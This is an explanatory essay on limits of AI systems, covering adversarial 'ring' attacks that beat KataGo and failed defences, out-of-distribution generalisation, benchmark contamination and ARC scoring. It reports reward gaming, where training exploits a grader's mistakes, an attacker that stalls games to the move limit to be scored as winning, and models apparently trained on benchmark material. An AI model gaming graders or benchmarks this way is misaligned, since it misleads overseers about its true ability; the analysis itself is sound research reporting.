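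Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, the attacker ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

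The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, passed in turn to end the game, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained another attacker, which found a more serious mistake. Its method has three steps:

1. Place a small group of stones that looks lost, so that KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
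2. Slowly surround the ring from outside.
3. Close off the ring's last escape before KataGo defends it, and capture the whole group.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. It could still have saved the ring of stones until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games, its estimate stayed above 99% for a long time and fell sharply shortly before the capture, often only one move before it.

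More search helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any person when it uses more than about 128 visits (search steps) per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also returned to five games KataGo had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five even when they gave it a billion visits at the last position where it could still have won.

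Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is not a good Go player. Amateurs beat it, including a novice who co-wrote the paper, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player and coauthor of the paper, studied the attacker's games and repeated the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

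### Attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

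In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They regarded Go as a favourable case because the programs play far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and playing well doesn't inherently conflict with resisting attack. They also knew which weakness to fix, and people can easily teach a novice to guard against it.

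Wu continued training KataGo, and in February 2024 he added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' new attackers. One used a different method, the "gift" attack, which led KataGo to give away two stones in order to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions then prevented the capture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search. Attacks with rings kept working, and a new one beat the May 2024 version of KataGo.

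In the second defence, KataGo and an attacker trained in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and soon beat it more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker usually found another variant of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played KataGo's intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

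The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a player with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This player reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

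The table shows how the strongest ring attack did against each version.

| Defence | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | 82% at 1 million |
| Wu's training, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Wu's training, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| Wu's training, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
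| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

KataGo was still vulnerable to this one kind of trap after well over a year of training against it. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that Wu's training made KataGo easier to beat, because each version faced a different attacker with a different amount of training.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may seldom see positions that neither side would choose, and rings of this kind are rare in normal games. They didn't test this explanation, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

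The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how a current network would fare. Researchers still rely on KataGo. *CheatBench* (2026) uses it as an opponent for AI agents, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its assessments of positions to measure the tension in a game.

### From a mistake to a ceiling

An argument from these results to a limit on ability could run as follows:

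1. A system that understood Go would not make this mistake.
2. KataGo makes it.
3. Therefore KataGo does not understand Go.
4. Therefore KataGo's ability is capped.

The experiments establish step 2 for every version the researchers attacked. Step 1 is also plausible, because the saving moves are easy to find. Wang and colleagues also built a position in which swapping the colours of a few stones breaks the ring without changing the score, the safety of any group or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which someone who knew why groups live or die would not do.

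The argument depends on what "understand" means. If it means choosing strong moves in nearly all the positions that come up in play, KataGo understands Go better than anyone, and step 1 is false. To reach step 3, the argument has to use "understand" to mean never missing a danger that a beginner would see. KataGo lacks that kind of understanding, but it already beats the people who have it, so lacking it doesn't imply a low level of play.

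Tseng and colleagues describe the defect more narrowly, as a failure to represent ring shapes, and the evidence for this diagnosis is good. To get from the diagnosis to step 4, a skeptic also needs the premise that a gap of this kind holds back the rest of a system's play.

KataGo's strength counts against that premise. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 512 visits the 2022 network was over 600 points above the best human player on the Elo scale, which converts a gap in rating into an expected result:

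expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 97%

By this estimate, KataGo would beat the world's best player about as often as the attacker beats KataGo. The rating is an extrapolation from games between programs, so the 97% is rough. But even top professionals normally can't beat KataGo when it uses this much search. If its ability has a cap, the cap is well above human level, and the ring attack doesn't show where it is.

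### Average and worst-case performance

KataGo can be so strong and so easy to beat because strength ratings and attacks measure different things. Let W(q) be its chance of beating opponent q, and D(q) the share of its games that it plays against q. Then

average performance = Σ D(q) × W(q)  
worst-case performance = min over q of W(q)

Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against anyone who uses the ring attack. If one opponent in a thousand uses it, KataGo's average win rate is 98.9%, which barely reflects the weakness. Its worst case is 3% however rare the attack is. As with robust accuracy, the measured worst case is only an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack may exist.

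An average is a good guide as long as the mix of opponents stays the same. Someone reviewing a game with KataGo can rely on it if nobody steers the game towards a ring. But more people may use a trick once it is public. If half of KataGo's opponents used it, KataGo's average in this example would fall to 51%.

Adaptive opponents are the clearest example of when worst-case performance matters more than average performance, because they need only one weakness and can use it repeatedly. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so losing to Pelrine's trick didn't make the next loss less likely. Pelrine also had no access to the bot's network, so attacks in Go can transfer between systems, as altered pictures do.

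In a safety-critical system, one failure can outweigh many successes, even without an opponent. A system that gains a dollar on each of 999,999 decisions and loses ten million dollars on the next is right 99.9999% of the time and leaves its owner about nine million dollars poorer. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving vehicles as areas where surprising failures could be dire. Whether a rare weakness is tolerable there depends on how often it comes up and how much harm it does, which an average success rate doesn't show.

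The worst case also matters when developers optimise one system against another's judgement, for example by training a model on grades from a second model. Training favours whatever raises the grade, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes, so it can work like an attack even though nobody intends one. *CheatBench* tests agents for this behaviour, known as reward gaming.

During training in the Go research, the gift attacker learned to drag out many games until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that this could let it win games it would have lost if play had continued. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. A heavier penalty then reduced the share to zero.

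### Is there a limit on trust?

The Go results are better evidence for a limit on how far people can trust these systems. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness, even one that led to an error a novice could avoid. Defending against the known attacks gave little assurance either, because new attackers found variants that look almost the same to a person. If researchers can't secure a program this skilled against a known weakness in a game with fixed rules, they have little reason to expect that greater skill alone will secure systems that do open-ended work.

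This is strong evidence about current methods, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. All the victims learned mainly through self-play and stayed frozen while the attackers adapted. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, using methods that maintain a population of players, or updating the defender while it is under attack. The main obstacle in their nine rounds was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The defences did have some effect, since attackers needed more training to beat the defended versions than to beat the original, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

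### Did the weakness hold KataGo back?

There is little sign that the weakness limited how capable the networks became. By similar rough estimates, the 2022 network needed about 128 visits to surpass the best human players and the December 2023 network needed about 64, yet both were vulnerable to the ring attack. The researchers' transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its play improved during training.

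The mistakes also seem avoidable for a neural network. In the games that KataGo lost by passing too early, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% just before the end. The attacker's much smaller network estimated the attacker's chance at 98.6%, and the attacker won 98.8% of the time. The attacker had trained on such games, so the comparison shows only that a network can learn to judge them.

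Training a system to resist attacks can reduce its general strength. After nine rounds of this training, the defended version of KataGo lost about two-thirds of its games against the original, with equal search. It was still far stronger than any person. The loss of strength is a tradeoff for robustness rather than a limit on ability, and a better method might reduce it.

The argument that an exploitable weakness doesn't limit how capable a system can become is weakest when the task is to beat opponents who know about the weakness, because the weakness then directly reduces ability. The 2022 version of KataGo, for example, would probably do badly in a tournament where everyone had studied Pelrine's games.

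## Do models fail outside the data they were trained on?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudges rings of stones because they were rare in its training. Marcus has made a similar complaint about neural networks since the late 1990s, when small networks he had trained to copy even binary numbers responded to 15 with 14. He thinks this failure causes most of the others, because a network that can't go beyond its examples needs a great many of them, fails when a task changes slightly, and is easily fooled by inputs unlike those examples.

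### Why 15 became 14

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, made the claim precise. Each input is a list of features, such as "the last binary digit is 0". An input lies inside the training space if each of its features occurred in training, even if the combination is new, and outside otherwise. A network trained only on even numbers never receives an input whose last binary digit is 1, so every odd number lies outside its training space.

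Training changes the weight between a hidden unit a (a unit in a middle layer) and an output unit j by

Δw = η × (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × hₐ

Here η is the learning rate, tⱼ is the correct output, oⱼ is the actual output, and hₐ is the activity of the hidden unit. For the last digit of an even number, tⱼ is always 0. If oⱼ is 0.4, hₐ is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.0048. Every example lowers the weight, so the unit learns to stay off.

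The formula doesn't include the other output units, so even if they have all learned to copy their digits, this doesn't affect how the last unit's weights change. The weights leading out of the last input unit don't change, because their formula multiplies by that unit's activity, which is 0 throughout training. When the network then receives 1111 (15), it answers 1110 (14).

Marcus got the same result with ten-digit numbers, and when he varied the number of hidden units and layers, the learning rate, and the order of the examples. He called the network's answer "a perfectly reasonable induction" but objected that people make a different one from the same examples.

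Because people have already seen odd numbers, Marcus first trained a network to copy both odd and even binary numbers, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even ones. It still couldn't reverse odd numbers. Reversing an even number moves its final 0 to the front, so the first output unit never had to switch on during the new task.

### Networks that do copy odd numbers

Some other networks pass the test. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes one in which a single input unit holds the whole number as a quantity and connects to a single output unit. The network has one weight to learn, and once that weight is 1 it copies every number, odd or even. But this design can't learn arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reran the even-and-odd task and described other designs that work. One is a convolutional network, which applies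 the same weights to each digit, so what it learns about one digit holds for the rest.

*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that networks must fail under a certain condition. Suppose a network has to learn to accept pairs of identical letters, and its training data contains no Y or Z. Swapping Y and Z in the second position leaves the training data unchanged but turns YY into YZ. If the learning algorithm is also unaffected by the swap, the trained network must rate YY and YZ equally, although only YY is a matching pair. Common networks behave this way when each letter has its own input unit. They generalised somewhat when each letter was represented by a pattern across several shared units.

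The failure therefore depends on the combination of network, training method and encoding. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus accepted that people could "hack together" any number of solutions to the copying task, which he had used only as an illustration, but he maintained that the problem is widespread. He gave the example of a mathematical system that could correctly add as many as six 1s but gave wrong answers for seven or more.

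The original argument also doesn't apply to today's language models. In 1998 Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and found that it couldn't complete "a blicket is a", because the new word had an output unit that training had never switched on. Today's models break an unfamiliar word into fragments that appeared in their training data, and they apply the same weights at every position in the text. By the 1998 definition, almost any English sentence now lies inside the training space.

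Marcus makes a broader claim in the more recent *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, where he writes that networks can generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. This applies to language models, but the boundary of a distribution is less clear than the one between even and odd numbers. If a critic decides whether a question was inside or outside the distribution only after seeing the answer, no result can count against the claim. Testing it requires an independent measure of how unfamiliar a question is.

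### Nobody outside knows what the models have seen

Such a measure is hard to get because developers train language models on much of the public internet and rarely say exactly what they included. The training data may also contain benchmark questions, a problem called contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list several ways this can happen. A developer may collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or later training data that imitates them. Some developers may add the questions deliberately to raise a score. Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data doesn't remove paraphrases.

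Reddy and Karmakar looked for contamination in six older models, including GPT-4o, using 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, a web search found much of the wording together with the right answer. Finding a question online doesn't show that a model trained on it, so they also hid one of the wrong options and asked each model to write it. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of memorisation, because knowing a subject doesn't normally tell anyone how an examiner worded a wrong answer. Sometimes, though, a model could work out the missing option from a pattern in the others.

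Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much weaker because it includes questions where the model filled in one missing word, which a good language model can often do from context. They also didn't measure how much contamination raised accuracy. They estimated an increase of about four points by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4.

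Writing new questions avoids contamination but doesn't settle whether models fail outside their training data, because a new question can still be a familiar kind. A sum that nobody has ever written down resembles millions of others. The reworded school problems in GSM-Symbolic were new in this sense, and the strongest models lost little accuracy on them when only names and numbers changed. Marcus's claim is about questions that differ in kind from the training data, so a good test has to control how different its questions are.

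### Improbable answers and unfamiliar lengths

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted, before running their tests, that a language model would be more accurate when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common in internet text. They reasoned that training rewards the model for predicting such text. They expected this effect even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where frequency should not matter. One such task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

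The procedure was identical in both cases, so the drop supports Marcus's view that models learn something narrower than the rule. But GPT-4 still got some improbable messages right, whereas the 1998 networks failed on every odd number. In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 did much better overall but was still less accurate when the answer was improbable.

Another approach is to train a model from scratch, so that the experimenter knows everything it has seen. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues taught small models to transform strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and to write out the intermediate steps. They then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply as the tests moved away from the training data, and the models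 often wrote plausible steps that led to wrong answers. A little extra training on the new kind of problem restored their performance. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as widening the range of familiar problems rather than learning to reason beyond it.

This is the cleanest modern version of Marcus's experiment, and it has the same drawback. The models were tiny and were trained only on letter strings. A model trained on millions of different tasks may learn more general procedures, and an experiment on small models can't rule that out.

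### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested large reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255.

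Accuracy on each puzzle collapsed to zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, although their output limit allowed more. According to Marcus, Anthropic's Claude scored below 80% on the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs and almost never succeeded with eight, and OpenAI's o3-mini did no better.

LeCun's compounding formula doesn't explain a fall that steep. Eight discs need about twice as many moves as seven, so by that formula a model that solves seven discs 75% of the time would still solve eight about 56% of the time.

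Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test itself caused much of the collapse. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to write. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, but the scoring still counted the models' answers as failures. In a brief trial, Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves rather than list the moves directly, and they wrote correct programs for fifteen discs.

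The objection about the river puzzle holds up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions, and models managed crossings with more than a hundred pairs. However, the output limit is a poor explanation for the failures at eight discs in the Hanoi puzzle. At ten tokens per move, the full list of moves takes about 2,500 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. Models also still struggled at around eight discs when the 2025 study let them work through the puzzle in stages.

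This is less clearly a failure outside the training data. As Marcus himself points out, programs that solve the puzzle are freely available on the web, so the models had very probably seen the solution many times. But they had seldom seen a correct list of 255 moves. Mirzadeh told Marcus that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one. Sinha and colleagues saw the same kind of trouble when they gave models a complete plan.

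Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. In the comments under his article, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight discs, and another reported a success with nine that they couldn't repeat at busy times of day. Single attempts by readers are weak evidence, but they suggest that eight discs is not a fixed limit.

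### NetHack, then and now

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus used a different example, the 1987 computer game NetHack, in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. At a contest in 2021, a program built entirely from hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. Marcus suspected that deep learning did worse because the game generates a new dungeon each time, so a player can't memorise the map and has to understand how the things in the dungeon relate to one another.

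Language-model agents still play NetHack badly. The website of BALROG, a benchmark of games for such agents, singles it out as an environment where models struggle. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) compared agents that chose the game's basic actions one at a time with agents that could call on skills written as code. These are its averages for GPT-5:

| Measure | Basic actions | Coded skills |
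|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 1.78% | 4.64% |
| Game score | 233 | 1,279 |
| Games that reached dungeon level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| Tokens per game | 13.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Cost per game | $50.41 | $6.44 |

The dungeons were new in both conditions, so their novelty can't account for the difference between 3% and 84%. Much of GPT-5's difficulty with basic actions must have come from having to string together thousands of small moves. *PRO-LONG* (2026) provides similar evidence. It gave a coding agent a searchable log of past events, and the agent did significantly better at NetHack with the log than without it.

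This also gives Marcus some support, because he argued for combining networks with symbolic programs, and the coded skills are symbolic programs. But his explanation for the 2021 result now looks incomplete. NetHack requires players to play consistently for long stretches and to cope with new maps, and the contest didn't test these separately. The game itself also isn't new to a language model, since players have published detailed guides to it.

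Even with the skills, GPT-5 completed less than 5% of the game, though later models may do better. They may also need less help from programmers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in its own symbolic shorthand.

### Is a new proof outside the training data?

Results in research mathematics seem to be the strongest evidence against Marcus. The research institute Epoch AI assembled 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the official budget. The model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions, because the problems were considered open, but a problem can stay on a list of open ones after someone has solved it in a paper that few people read.

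A defender of Marcus could answer that the proofs probably combine techniques that appear many times in the training data. That may well be true, and it is true of most proofs by people. The 1998 definition places any new combination of familiar elements inside the training space, however original it is, so a new proof wouldn't refute the original claim. But this reading removes most of what made the claim worrying. If interpolation can solve problems that mathematicians had left open, a system that only interpolates may still be very capable.

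The proofs don't show that Astra has the ability Marcus's experiment tested, either. Copying a number means applying one rule to every case, including cases that look different from the examples. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts failed before it. Astra could therefore find a new proof and still be unreliable at following a simple rule on unusual inputs, as GPT-4 was with improbable messages. The 66 problems Astra didn't solve are weak evidence of such unreliability, because people had failed to solve them too.

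Whether Astra generalises in the disputed sense depends on how well it does on tasks that have rules people find easy but take a form unfamiliar to the model. An open problem in mathematics is unfamiliar but also very hard, so a failure could come from its unfamiliarity or its difficulty.

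## What has the ARC benchmark shown about learning new tasks?

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed the ARC benchmark to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Its puzzles are new to everyone who takes the test, but people find them fairly easy. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, argued that AI research should focus less on beating people at tests of skill and more on how systems acquire skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, quotes him distinguishing between "intelligence, which is a process, and the output of that process which is skill".

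### Intelligence as efficiency

A program can become very good at one game because programmers gave it a lot of knowledge or because it practised millions of times. Neither says much about how it would cope with a different game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

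intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Generalising is hard when a task has little in common with what the system has already met. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them using the lengths of the shortest possible programs. He designed his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), to control for them instead. Every test puzzle is new, and the only prior knowledge the puzzles require is "Core Knowledge" that people have from infancy, such as the idea of an object and simple geometry.

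### One puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In one of the public puzzles, the input is three cells wide and the output is nine. With filled cells as squares, a pair might look like this:

```
Input      Output
■ ■ ·      ■ ■ ·  ■ ■ ·  · · ·
· · ■      · · ■  · · ■  · · ·
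· · ·      · · ·  · · ·  · · ·

           · · ·  · · ·  ■ ■ ·
           · · ·  · · ·  · · ■
           · · ·  · · ·  · · ·

           · · ·  · · ·  · · ·
           · · ·  · · ·  · · ·
           · · ·  · · ·  · · ·
```

The output has room for nine copies of the input but contains only three, placed where the input has filled cells: top left, top middle and middle right. So the rule is to replace each filled cell with a copy of the whole pattern and each empty cell with a blank block. A second input-output pair lets the solver check this rule.

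Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run competitions on the benchmark. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on average on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require solvers to apply several rules in sequence or interpret symbols, and they take people about 300 seconds.

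### How the scores on the grid puzzles rose

| Date | Version | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Early language models | near 0% | – |
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner, program search | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | 1 | Competition entry, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7% | – |
| November 2026 | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | $0.17 |
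| May 2025 | 2 | o3 | 3% | – |
| 2025 | 2 | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | 2 | Poetiq, using GPT-5.2 (public puzzles) | 75% | under $8 |
| July 2026 | 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | $0.50 |

The November results come from ARC Prize by way of the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The winner of the 2020 ARC competition hardly learned anything. Its makers wrote a library of simple operations on grids, and the program tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. A wrong combination rarely matches every example, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with each added step. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step programs. Solvers of this kind led the field for three more years without coming close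 to solving the benchmark.

In 2024, some systems used test-time training, which briefly trains the network on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. Because each puzzle has few examples, the system usually adds rotated or recoloured copies. The network's weights therefore differ slightly for each puzzle. NVARC used test-time training a year later, with a small network of 4 billion parameters and a large supply of artificial puzzles.

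Reasoning models such as o3 adapt without changing their weights. They write out a guess at the rule, compare it with the examples, and try again if it fails. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes most of the later gains to this process. It reports that base models, which answer without this process, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in size and training data. This is good evidence for the skeptics' view that bigger networks and more text would not be enough, though not evidence that deep learning was the wrong tool, since reasoning models are also neural networks.

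*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC could differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. This matters because ARC is meant to measure efficiency, though cost also depends on chip prices and how much profit a company wants to make.

### Did the models learn the test?

Training on enough puzzles of the same kind could raise a model's scores without making it any better at learning, because a private puzzle would then be new to it only in the details. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over.

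ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

The slip shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that. In December 2025 The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributed the rise to optimisation for the benchmark. Chollet's formula counts such practice as experience, which should lower a system's intelligence for any given score, but the published scores are not adjusted for it.

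### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. With no instructions, the player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make the games. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar signs, and avoided copying existing games. They checked that random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy opening levels. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately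 different, so that practising on the public set helps less.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model earns

(h / a)²

for that level, with a small allowance for beating the person. Thinking is free, so only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that finishes all five with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. One that matches the person on four levels and fails the fifth scores 67%.

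When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5%. An agent that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and completed no others would have scored about 7%, so the models were either failing even the tutorial levels or finishing them very inefficiently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often recognized what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Sometimes they dropped a correct idea or held on to a wrong one.

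### How people did

ARC Prize states that humans solve 100% of these games, but that figure follows from how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game without training at a testing centre in San Francisco, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. An ordinary person might therefore fail many of the games. ARC-AGI-2 has a similar guarantee, based on tests with more than 400 untrained people. People can solve every puzzle in it, but this doesn't mean that the average person would solve them all.

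The human standard for counting actions is also higher than the average tester's performance. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it and uses a middling performer, such as the third of five, leaving out those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and it made the estimate in a post about its results on the easier public games. Still, the scoring rule makes a score well below 100% likely, since anyone who fails the last levels loses a large share of the points.

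### The effect of the harness

By September the best score had risen above 1%, but the size of the increase depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its notes. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes a model writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

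| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (about $475 per game) | 99.9% (about $340) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (about $440) | 100% (about $75) |

The costs per game are ARC Prize's totals divided by 55. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that ARC Prize confirmed the 100% score.

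TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for about two months. Sol also did better with more memory. OpenAI reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

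GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. Much of the shortfall on the standard harness was therefore due to Astra lacking a memory of its earlier thinking, not an inability to work out the rules. On the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost of the whole set from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

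*ARC-AGI-3* had said that the official ranking would exclude harnesses, for good reason. One harness, built by researchers who had seen three of the public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Its makers had in effect supplied some of the intelligence. The Provider Adapter is different because it saves the model's reasoning, which is useful for any long task and contains no hints about the games. A human player also remembers why she made her last move. The adapter's score fairly measures what a customer can buy, but the standard score is better for comparing companies on equal terms.

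Small systems remain far behind. Competition entries run offline for at most nine hours, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes one that scored 16.53% on the hidden games. Its subtitle attributes most of the difficulty to perception rather than planning. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite about large models, because Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly from the same grid once it had a good strategy. Both conclusions could be right, since a small model may well misread a grid that a large one reads correctly.

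### Did the models pass the skeptics' test?

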